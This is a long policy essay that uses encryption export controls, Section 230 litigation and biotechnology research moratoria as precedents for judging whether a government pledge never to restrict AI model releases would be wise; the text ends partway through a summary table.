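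In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection changed the browser's request to ask the website for an old export-grade key of 512 bits. (This kind of key, which helps set up the connection, has to be much longer than the keys that scramble the messages.) Many browsers had a bug that made them accept the weak key. The attacker could break it in about eight hours on rented computers, for about $100, and then read or alter the traffic between browser and website. More than a third of secure websites with valid certificates would supply such keys, including White House and NSA sites.

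A second attack, Logjam, followed in May. It exploited a flaw in the connection procedure itself, so it worked even on browsers without the FREAK bug. About 8 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable, and most of these used the same 512-bit prime number. After about a week of computation on that number, researchers could break individual connections in a minute or two.

Researchers discovered both attacks, and nobody has shown that criminals used them on a large scale. Still, the export limits kept causing losses long after the government lifted them, while the formula for the value of the option treats a mistaken restriction as a single loss, L. A badly designed restriction on AI releases could also cause lasting losses, for example if developers built a weaker version of a safety tool for foreign customers and those customers kept using it for years.

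The intelligence the United States lost is much harder to estimate. Clinton's 1996 order kept even the facts about foreign encryption products out of public view and out of court, because he thought they would expose classified information. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included getting weaknesses put into commercial encryption products. This suggests that the agency had lost valuable access and found expensive ways to recover some of it. But there is no public record of the messages the agency could not read, so outsiders cannot tell whether the loss led to any deaths.

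On the public evidence, the government was probably right to relax the controls. A 1999 George Washington University survey counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. Continued controls would have inconvenienced American companies and their customers while stopping few determined adversaries. In the formula, e (the share of harm that a restriction prevents) had fallen close to zero, and a mistaken restriction would have done considerable damage.

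### Is publishing code protected speech?

If the constitution protects the publication of code, the government may be unable to restrict some releases, whether or not it makes a pledge. The main test was a lawsuit by Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Its source code, the text that programmers write and read, filled fewer than four printed pages. In 1992 the State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish the code, or even a paper explaining it. The department dropped its objection to the paper in 1995, after he sued.

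According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held for the first time in April 1996 that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. That December she ruled against the State Department's licensing system, just after Clinton had ordered licensing moved to the Commerce Department. In 1997 she found the Commerce Department's rules unconstitutional too.

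In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her by two votes to one. Cryptographers had testified that they use source code to explain ideas to one another, and the government had produced no contrary evidence. Its lawyers argued that code differs from a recipe or blueprint because it can directly control a computer. The majority replied that speech does not lose its protection because it has a practical function, and that people have to translate source code into object code, the ones and zeros a machine can run, before a computer can use it.

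The licensing system was a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before someone may publish. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the president, and that an applicant who lost could not go to court. The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow. They did not hold that all software is speech, and in a footnote they left open whether object code qualifies.

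Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics like Bernstein sometimes use source code to express ideas, but he thought that most people who receive it want to keep their messages secret. He considered exporting the code more like exporting a tool. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The opinion therefore has no force as precedent, although people still cite it. The January 2000 rule took effect before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to Patel.

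Bernstein continued his lawsuit, arguing that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer said officials would not use the rules to prosecute cryptographers doing legitimate research. Judge Patel dismissed the case in 2003 but told Bernstein he could return to court if the government seriously threatened to enforce the rules (McCullagh 2003, *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*).

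Bernstein's lawyers complained that the government kept changing the rules to derail the case. Some evidence supports this, but the White House had announced its new policy two weeks before the court agreed to rehear the case, and it was also under pressure from industry and Congress. Whatever its motive, the government stopped using most of its power to control encryption before the courts could settle whether it had that power.

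Another case, involving the law professor Peter Junger, went a little further. Junger wanted to post encryption code on his course website, according to *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech* (2001), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code. That ruling still stands, but the judges did not decide whether the export controls were lawful. They returned the case to the lower court because the rules had changed. They also recognised that national security can outweigh protected speech, in a passage quoted in Linux Today's *Source Code is Protected under the First Amendment*.

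In 2001 the Second Circuit held that even object code can be speech. It still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

Model weights are closer to object code than to source code, but Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, argue that publishing them should still count as speech. They quote Patel's 1996 comparison of code to a player piano roll, which directs a machine and is still music, and argue that weights likewise communicate information to a computer. They would also apply the strictest constitutional test to any rule that made developers train models to answer in ways the government preferred.

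This argument is plausible but has little precedent behind it. Patel was ruling on source code, so her remarks about object code did not decide the case, and the appeals panel that agreed with her deliberately left the question of object code open. Nobody can read ideas in a model's billions of weights the way a cryptographer can read them in Snuffle's source code. Researchers do publish weights so that others can study models and check results, which might earn some protection. But Nelson's objection is stronger for weights, since the great majority of people who download a model want to use it rather than study it.

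A court that accepted the argument could still allow some restrictions. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, suggested in comments to the NTIA that the government may need to tailor its rules on open models to satisfy the First Amendment (CDT 2024). A law with clear criteria, a short deadline and quick access to a judge would avoid the main faults that the Ninth Circuit panel found. A ban on publication without such safeguards would probably be much harder to justify. The panel noted that the government would have to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and a 5 percent chance that a model is dangerous would not meet that standard.

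### How far the comparison with AI holds

A government cannot recall encryption software or model weights once people have copied them. Foreign suppliers also weaken controls on both, as companies abroad did by selling encryption in the 1990s and Chinese developers do now with AI models. In 2026, American officials and their critics were debating export controls on AI models. Such controls would again raise the question of whether posting a file online is an export.

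A single graduate student wrote the encryption program Snuffle, whereas training a leading AI model takes a large company, a great deal of money and thousands of specialised chips. Officials can therefore identify most developers before they release a model, so restrictions could prevent more of the harm than they did with encryption. This advantage shrinks as training becomes cheaper, and it disappears for models already published.

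Encryption and AI models also do harm in different ways. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it. It can hide a criminal's plans, but it does not help the criminal make a weapon, and police can look for other evidence. A capable AI model can also protect people, such as by finding software flaws before attackers do. But the same model might give an attacker new abilities, and defenders may have no quick way to prevent the harm other than keeping the model from the attacker. The success of relaxing encryption controls is therefore weak evidence that releasing every future model would be safe.

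Officials in 2000 also knew much more about what they were releasing than AI developers know about what their next model will do. Encryption with a 128-bit key did one well-understood job, and newer products would do the same. Waiting would have taught officials little, so the quasi-option value of keeping the controls was low. The Clinton administration nonetheless continued to review commercial encryption products before they were sold. An absolute pledge would forbid such a review of AI models.

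## What happened after Section 230 gave online platforms lasting immunity?

Officials who relaxed encryption controls in 2000 knew roughly what strong encryption would do. Congress knew much less about the internet when it passed Section 230 in February 1996, before Google existed and eight years before Facebook launched. The law protects websites and other online services from most lawsuits over what their users post.

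Section 230 has no end date. Congress can repeal it by an ordinary vote, but in almost 31 years it has amended the law only twice, and the 1998 amendment only required services to tell customers about parental controls. Section 230 is probably the closest American precedent for a lasting promise about an immature technology. The precedent is partial because Section 230 limits lawsuits, while a pledge never to restrict AI releases would limit the government's own power to act.

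### From Prodigy to Zeran

In October 1994 an unknown user of Prodigy, an early online service, accused the securities firm Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud on a bulletin board. The firm, whose president later pleaded guilty to fraud, sued Prodigy for libel. A court had earlier compared Prodigy's rival CompuServe to a library or a newsstand, which cannot check everything it carries, as the Digital Media Law Project recounts. Prodigy, however, screened posts with staff and software. In May 1995 a New York judge held that this editorial control made Prodigy as responsible for the posts as if it had originated them, according to MediaLawLetter (1995).

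After this ruling, a service that removed nothing faced less legal risk than one that removed some offensive posts and missed others. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to correct this. The text, available on govinfo, bars courts from treating an online service or its users as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. It also protects services that remove material in good faith. It overrides conflicting state laws but does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

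Another part of the law, which reads almost like a pledge, declares a policy of keeping the market for online services "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". But this is only a statement of aims, and Congress passed a children's online privacy law two years later.

Congress paired Section 230's immunity with a restriction in the same law, the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in 1997, but the immunity remained.

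A second court ruling that year made the immunity much broader. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Zeran v. America Online, Inc. (4th Cir.)*, someone posted a hoax advertisement on America Online (AOL) six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995. It offered T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack and gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the advertisement. Zeran received many angry calls and death threats. He complained to AOL, but similar advertisements kept appearing, and he sued.

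Zeran reasonably argued that AOL became liable once he had told it about the hoax, because Section 230 mentions publishers and speakers but not distributors. Libel law holds publishers responsible for everything they print, but holds distributors such as bookshops responsible only if they know or should know that something is defamatory. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. Judge Harvie Wilkinson held that a distributor is a kind of publisher, and reasoned that if complaints made services liable, they would delete whatever anyone complained about.

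FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that Wilkinson went well beyond the statute by reading a provision written to encourage screening as a plan to promote free speech. Justice Clarence Thomas raised similar doubts in 2020. But other courts followed the ruling, and by 2010 *Fourth Circuit Augments Protections*, by Carome, Jain and Coleman, whose law firm had represented AOL, called it a "landmark case". The ruling let services leave up a post they knew to be defamatory without liability, which the text does not plainly allow. Courts had narrowed the ban on internet taxes but widened this immunity, so the drafter of an AI pledge could not be sure how broadly courts would read it.

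### Why Congress has not repealed it

Section 230 lasted partly because people built their plans around it, which is why many repealable laws last. Review sites, discussion forums and Wikipedia publish what strangers write without checking it first. Users rely on the law too, since it protects someone who forwards another person's message. Judges added a long line of rulings that lawyers could cite to get cases dismissed.

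In 2020 both main presidential candidates, Donald Trump and Joe Biden, called for the repeal of Section 230. That December Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not include the repeal, and Congress overrode the veto within ten days.

The law's opponents also want different things. Rep. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, complains in *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (2025) that the law lets companies remove too much. She accuses Congress of "legislative malpractice" for granting broad authority without a sunset clause. A day after she introduced her bill, senators introduced another for nearly the opposite reason. Sen. Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025) blames the companies for leaving up material that leads to the abuse of children.

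The U.S. Senate's *S. 3546* (2025), which has five sponsors from each party, would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill became law. If Congress did not agree on a replacement in that time, the immunity would end. Critics quoted by The Washington Times (2026) fear that platforms would then either censor too much or stop moderating, much the same choice that Prodigy faced in 1995.

The Senate bill had not left committee by the middle of 2026, according to Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3546*. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that in November some senators still hoped to pass online safety measures through the annual defence bill.

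### The one large exception

Congress has cut back the immunity itself only once. Three women sued Backpage, a classified-ads website, because traffickers had sold them through advertisements there when they were minors. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred their claims and that any remedy would have to come from Congress. Two years later Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), by 97 votes to 2 in the Senate.

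FOSTA removed the immunity for certain federal lawsuits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. It also made running a website with the intent to promote prostitution a federal crime. Supporters expected the law to help law enforcement go after the sites that traffickers used, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021).

Prosecutors brought only one case under the new offence in three years, according to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Prosecutors told the GAO that the law was new and that other laws had already worked well for them. Reason notes that the Justice Department had filed at least 11 cases against commercial sex platforms since 2014, mostly for money laundering and racketeering.

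The Backpage case suggests that the new offence added little. Federal agents seized the site five days before President Trump signed FOSTA, using criminal laws that Section 230 had never blocked. The immunity had, however, kept victims from suing.

FOSTA had considerable side effects. Within days of the Senate vote, Craigslist, a much larger classified-ads site, closed its personals section, including the lawful advertisements, to avoid risking its other services. Platforms for commercial sex moved overseas, which the GAO attributes to both FOSTA and the Backpage seizure. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* cites studies suggesting that the law probably put sex workers in more danger, because people who had found clients online had to work on the street.

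The two events came days apart, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage FOSTA alone caused. Gretta Goodwin, the GAO official responsible for the report, told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it might be premature to call the law useless after only three years. Some of the law's supporters would also count the closure of such sites as a success.

Even so, Craigslist's reaction suggests how AI developers might respond to a pledge with a vague exception for dangerous models. Congress wrote a fairly narrow exception to Section 230, and Craigslist, which was not its target, withdrew a whole service rather than find out how courts would read it. Brookings adds that Congress showed little interest in the GAO's findings, which is a poor sign for any plan that depends on legislators correcting their mistakes later.

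### What the immunity did for investment and speech

American online services attracted enormous investment after 1996, but how much of that investment the immunity caused is unclear. Section 230 covered every American service at once, so there is no unprotected group of American websites to compare them with. Galasso and Luo could make that kind of comparison between medical implants and other devices.

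Supporters of Section 230 often compare the United States with Europe, where a service can lose its protection once it knows it is hosting something illegal. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, argues that Europe's rules and courts have kept it from growing its own large platforms. But in the *Economist* article he quotes, the cause is decades of regulation across the whole economy, and liability for users' posts is a small part of that. European start-ups also had less venture capital and a market divided by language. China produced Tencent and ByteDance while holding platforms responsible for what users posted, though it also kept out most of their American rivals.

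Immunity probably encouraged investment, since a business that publishes millions of strangers' posts could hardly put a dollar value on the risk of being sued over each one. The size of that effect is a guess, and so is G, the value of the extra investment a pledge brings when investors believe it.

There is better evidence that immunity protects speech. A service earns almost nothing from any single post but could lose a lot in court, so it has good reason to delete anything that might bring a lawsuit. Craigslist did roughly that. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned in an August 2026 article that weaker protection would lead services to take down posts after baseless legal threats.

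Critics point to people whom the same protection left without a remedy. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent more than a thousand men to his home and workplace. Herrick and others complained to Grindr about a hundred times, but courts dismissed most of his case under Section 230. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit likewise rejected claims that Facebook had helped incite violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (2026).

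Some of these plaintiffs would have lost even without the immunity, because they would still have had to prove that the company broke a legal duty and caused the harm. But early dismissal also ends a case before the company has to hand over its internal documents, so courts and legislators learned less about what companies knew and what they could have prevented. Immunity from lawsuits can therefore delay the information needed to decide whether to keep the immunity. A pledge that left liability unchanged would avoid this problem.

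### Platforms that choose what people see

In 1996, when Congress passed Section 230, the typical online service was a bulletin board that showed messages in order. Platforms now choose what to show each person, often using software that predicts what will hold their attention. Congress could not have foreseen this, and courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers it.

Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died in 2021 after TikTok recommended a video of people choking themselves until they passed out, and her mother sued. In 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that a platform's recommendations are its own speech, so Section 230 did not protect TikTok from liability for them. The court relied on a Supreme Court opinion from that year that treated a platform's selection of posts as expression protected by the First Amendment.

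A New York appeals court ruled the other way in July 2025. Survivors and relatives of the victims of a racist mass shooting at a Buffalo supermarket had sued several platforms for radicalising the gunman. The majority held that recommending posts is part of publishing them, and that the First Amendment also protects it, according to Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025). This reading seems closer to the text of the law, because a newspaper editor who chooses which letters to print makes an expressive choice and is still publishing other people's letters. The Third Circuit's reading would leave little immunity for any service that ranks posts, but it better accounts for how much a modern platform contributes.

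New York's highest court avoided the question in November 2026 when it dismissed the Buffalo claims by four votes to three (Peltz 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). For Meta, Alphabet and Reddit, the majority ruled that the gunman's decision to kill broke the chain of causation, so it did not need to decide whether Section 230 applied. Goldman (2026) points out in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* that the court expressly limited this ruling to unusual facts. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who cast the deciding vote, doubted that the court's older test for "traditional editorial functions" could settle whether modern platforms qualify. The US Supreme Court had also left the question undecided in a 2023 case about YouTube's recommendations.

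The immunity has also weakened procedurally. Thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive. When a trial judge let many of the claims go ahead, Meta appealed immediately, arguing that Section 230 gave it a right not to face trial. The Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that the law provides only a defence against liability, so a company usually has to wait until the trial is over to appeal.

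Meta had relied on a sentence saying that "no cause of action may be brought" under conflicting state law. The House version of 1995 did not contain it. Negotiators added it while making what they called "minor modifications", and hardly anyone debated it in 1996. Thirty years later, the judges thought it unlikely that the negotiators had slipped in such a rare privilege.

In Techdirt, Masnick calls the ruling a serious blow because he thinks the law's main benefit is getting bad cases thrown out at the earliest stage. This somewhat overstates the ruling's effect, since judges can still dismiss a case at the start, and another federal appeals court had reached the same conclusion in 2016. But a small forum that loses its first motion may have to settle because it cannot afford a trial. Meta can afford one, and it still uses the law as a defence. After a Los Angeles verdict against Meta and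 Google for harming a young woman's mental health, Meta argued that she was addicted to other people's content, not the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

The promise of immunity has therefore lost part of its value to investors in these companies, even though Congress did not change the text. A pledge on AI releases would face the same risk, which would lower k, the chance that the pledge holds when it matters.

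### Does the immunity cover what AI writes?

Section 230 protects a service only for information that someone else provides. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so its developer seems to be at least partly responsible for them. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit denied immunity to a flatmate-finding website that had contributed much less to its content. The site had required users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, and the court held that it had helped to create the answers.

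A developer could reply that a chatbot only responds to a user's request and recombines what other people have written. This argument is somewhat persuasive when the chatbot quotes a web page, as a search engine does, but much less so when it invents a crime and accuses a real person of it.

Cox and Wyden said in 2023 that they did not think their law covered text written by AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during the YouTube case. These remarks don't bind courts. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, two of the current repeal's sponsors, introduced a bill that year that would have denied the immunity to generative AI, but it did not pass. *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that courts should hold the companies accountable.

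Some early lawsuits over chatbots went ahead without settling whether Section 230 applied to them. In 2025 a Georgia judge applied ordinary libel law and rejected a radio host's claim that ChatGPT had defamed him. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, over her son's suicide. The company relied mainly on the First Amendment in its defense, and in May 2025 the judge let most of her case proceed.

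For open-weight models, Section 230 may protect the repository more than the developer. Hugging Face mostly hosts files that other people upload, much as AOL hosted other people's messages, so it has a fair claim to immunity if a court accepts that weights are "information". The developer has a much weaker claim because it created the weights. Neither could use Section 230 to stop Congress from restricting the release itself, because a later federal statute would prevail over it.

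## What do moratoria in biotechnology show about reversing course?

Section 230's protection for online platforms is still in force, though the internet has changed greatly since Congress passed the law. Supporters of a pledge on AI releases usually fear that a restriction will last too long instead, with officials imposing it "for now" and keeping it long after the reason for it has gone. Biology is a good place to check this because scientists and governments have several times stopped a line of work over a danger they could not yet measure, and then had to decide when to start again.

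### The pause on recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. They usually used a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to give these bacteria DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, but he put the experiment off after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and settled in people.

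In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They admitted that the danger was only potential and that some worthwhile work would have to wait. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write rules, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

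The letter had no legal force, but scientists seem to have complied. The meeting took place that February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with about 140 people, mostly biologists. They agreed to end the seven-month pause for most experiments and to match the precautions to the apparent risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed laboratories and filtered air, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They put a few experiments off limits for the time being.

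The NIH made this scheme binding on the researchers it funded. Its guidelines, issued in June 1976, set four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (used for the deadliest viruses), and banned six kinds of experiment.

Evidence that the rules were too strict emerged quickly. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that researchers could not accidentally turn the laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then ran one of the feared experiments under P4 conditions, the strictest level of containment. They put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria rarely passed the infection to the mice, and the virus itself was far more dangerous. The NIH loosened the rules in steps.

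| Date in force | What the NIH changed |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Lowered the precautions for most experiments, exempted some completely, and let the NIH director grant exceptions to the bans |
| January 1980 | Moved most work in the standard strain of *E. coli* to the lowest level, P1 |
| July 1981 | Exempted most of that work |
| April 1982 | Replaced the remaining bans with case-by-case approval |

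The guidelines have lasted nearly 50 years. In early 1982 the NIH's advisory committee rejected a proposal to make them voluntary, although David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, was one of the proposal's two sponsors. In August 2026 the NIH published a draft policy to replace them. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new policy would remove red tape for low-risk work but extend to all biohazards. These would include toxins, prions and natural germs that cause human disease, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026). A sceptic could fairly say that a temporary precaution became a permanent office with a growing remit. But the work that alarmed Berg's group in 1974 has been routine for more than 40 years.

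### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives germs new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. Many of these experiments are harmless, and the argument is about the few that might make a virus capable of causing a pandemic. In 2011 two teams adapted a deadly bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. Flu researchers then voluntarily paused such work for about a year.

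Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts a run of accidents at American government laboratories in the summer of 2014. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were potentially exposed to anthrax, the agency shipped out a dangerous flu virus by mistake, and someone found vials of smallpox in an unsecured storeroom. That October the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for work reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The head of a funding agency could make an exception for research urgently needed for public health or national security.

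The pause had no end date and would last until the government adopted a new policy. Officials hoped to do that in less than a year, with six months for expert advice and three for writing the policy. The expert board finished its recommendations in June 2016, after 20 months, and the new policy took another 18. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, more than two years later than officials had hoped.

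Under the P3CO framework, which replaced the funding pause, a review group in the health department had to review proposals for work on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" before the NIH could fund them. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) defines these as germs that someone has made more contagious or more deadly, and that are likely to spread widely and kill or sicken many people. Reviewers applied eight criteria, such as whether a safer experiment could answer the same question equally well.

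Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for stricter rules, saw a weakness in that criterion. If researchers ask whether one particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can answer the question, so the proposal always passes. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said he would have liked to see the framework working before the pause ended (CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*).

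The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump told officials to revise or replace it. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to produce a new policy, but they took 441 days.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for such research. The ban covers experiments on any biological agent, not just three kinds of virus, that have a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as drug resistance or easier spread, and could seriously harm society. A single independent body reviews proposals that might fall under the ban and should normally answer within 90 days. The government can still fund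 computer-only work, including the design of new agents, unless it involves a country or institution on its list of concern.

The suspension continued after the policy was finished. The 2025 order had set it to last "at least" until then, and the new policy extended it until agencies had issued their own guidance and the review body existed. The review body was due by 18 October 2026. The policy is inconsistent about the deadline for the guidance, giving 120 days in one place and 180 in another, so it falls in either November 2026 or January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline. In early September 2026, 16 months after the order, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the flagged projects as paused.

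### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

Under European Union (EU) rules, a company needed approval to sell a genetically modified (GM) crop, and the member states voted on any application that one of them disputed. The approvals stopped after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. No law imposed a moratorium, and the EU later denied that there had been one.

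The new rules took effect in April 2004. A month later the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved a GM sweetcorn for sale as food, ending a halt that had lasted five years and seven months.

By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the WTO. They relied on an agreement about food safety and plant and animal health that the EU had accepted when the WTO began in 1995, before farmers anywhere grew GM crops on a large scale. The agreement lets each member choose how much protection it wants, but requires members to base safety measures on a scientific risk assessment and to complete approval procedures "without undue delay".

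The panel of trade experts reported in September 2006. It faulted the EU on two counts:

- The halt had caused undue delay, both in general and for 24 of the 27 products the panel examined.
- Six member states had banned individual GM products that the EU had already approved, and no risk assessment supported those bans. The EU's own scientific committees had reviewed the evidence and found no reason to change their favourable opinions.

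The EU had argued that it was prudent to wait for better science and rules. The panel answered that a government in doubt could refuse a product and reconsider later, or approve it for a limited time or with conditions, but generally had to decide. The panel did not rule on whether GM crops are safe, and it did not object to the EU requiring approval before sale. It also rejected the claim that the moratorium needed a risk assessment, because it considered the moratorium a procedural decision rather than a safety measure.

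An earlier trade promise limited how the EU could restrict GM crops but left it the power to do so. The limit worked slowly, as the ruling came more than three years after the complaint and more than two years after the halt had ended. The threat of a ruling may have had more influence than the ruling itself, though the EU was already writing the labelling rules that the five governments had asked for.

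The ruling did not open Europe's fields to GM crops either. Several governments kept or added bans on growing them, and in 2015 the EU let member states ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. Seventeen banned it throughout their territory, and Belgium and the United Kingdom banned it in part of theirs. But the Commission has approved dozens of GM crops for import as food and animal feed, since European livestock farmers depend on imported soya, most of which is GM. Farmers who might have grown GM crops had much less to lose from the bans, and many of their customers were hostile to GM food.

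### How much did caution cost?

Recombinant DNA research is the strongest evidence that caution need not slow a field much. The general pause lasted seven months and covered only some experiments. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, was founded in 1976, made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and had it approved for sale in 1982. The NIH guidelines may also have spared scientists more burdensome regulation. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research in 1977, but none passed, partly because the NIH already had rules.

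A local pause also did little lasting harm. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to suspend their riskier recombinant DNA work. A panel of residents, none of them specialists in the field, recommended letting the work proceed with some extra safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

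The evidence for the opposite view comes from 1976 to 1979. Genentech moved quickly partly because its scientists built the insulin gene chemically, and the guidelines did not cover synthetic DNA. A rival Harvard team wanted to copy the natural human gene, which required a P4 laboratory. In 1978 its members flew to one at Porton Down, a British military research site, and found that their samples contained rat DNA. Cancer researchers probably lost more, because the rules kept them from copying the genes of tumour viruses for several years. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon attacked the rules as a response to an imaginary danger.

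Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA research, and both critics and defenders of the restrictions cite this as support. If the danger was never real, the guidelines prevented nothing and the lost years were wasted. But Berg's group could not have known that in 1974, so a short pause to find out was reasonable. This defence is weaker for the 1978 rules, because by then the scientists who knew the bacteria best had already given their opinion of the risk.

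*A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea 2014) gives the best argument that little was lost in the 2014 pause. The institute that funded most of the affected research sent letters about 18 grants or contracts, while it had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year. By the end of the pause, the NIH had also used the exception clause to let about half of the affected projects resume. Critics of the research also doubted its benefits. Lipsitch told Undark that a mutation that crippled a flu virus in the laboratory later helped a related strain spread around the world, so the laboratory result would have misled anyone who used it for prediction.

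Virologists interviewed by Undark describe more harm than a count of grants would show. All of Andrew Pekosz's laboratory work on ordinary seasonal flu at Johns Hopkins was put on hold, and he suspects that reviewers misread it as dangerous. Seema Lakdawala, then at the University of Pittsburgh, received weakened bird flu viruses in 2017, and the university's safety officers brought police to confiscate them. She says the university eventually accepted that the viruses were harmless, and she now avoids such work. These are individual accounts, and the university told Undark that it had followed its procedures. Still, they resemble Craigslist's response to FOSTA, which was to close a lawful service to avoid a rule that was not aimed at it.

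Review could be slow even after the pause ended. In February 2022 a team applied to the NIH to study why certain mutations helped the Covid-19 virus spread, using a weakened form of the virus. The P3CO reviewers rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

The 2025 suspension has reached further than the 2014 pause. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 suspended awards on tuberculosis alone, and a letter from an NIH official listed another 172 awards for possible suspension. The order affects tuberculosis research because it covers work that makes germs resistant to drugs, which scientists often do to study how drugs fail. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American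 Society for Microbiology objects to the July 2026 policy because it defines its categories too broadly and will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Even Lipsitch, who wants strict controls, thinks the wording could turn out "too permissive" or "too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

The halt on GM crops did little harm to European shoppers, who had plenty of other food. American exporters lost most of their European maize sales, which the US government valued at about $300 million a year. Poorer countries may have suffered more. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia refused GM maize offered as food aid. Its government said it doubted the maize was safe, and it also feared losing exports to Europe if GM seed got into local fields. It is hard to say how much the European halt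 added to these fears, but an EU assessment would never have counted this kind of harm.

### Why some restrictions ended sooner

| Restriction | When it was supposed to end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Once scientists had assessed the hazards, with a meeting planned for early 1975 | Ended for most work in February 1975 |
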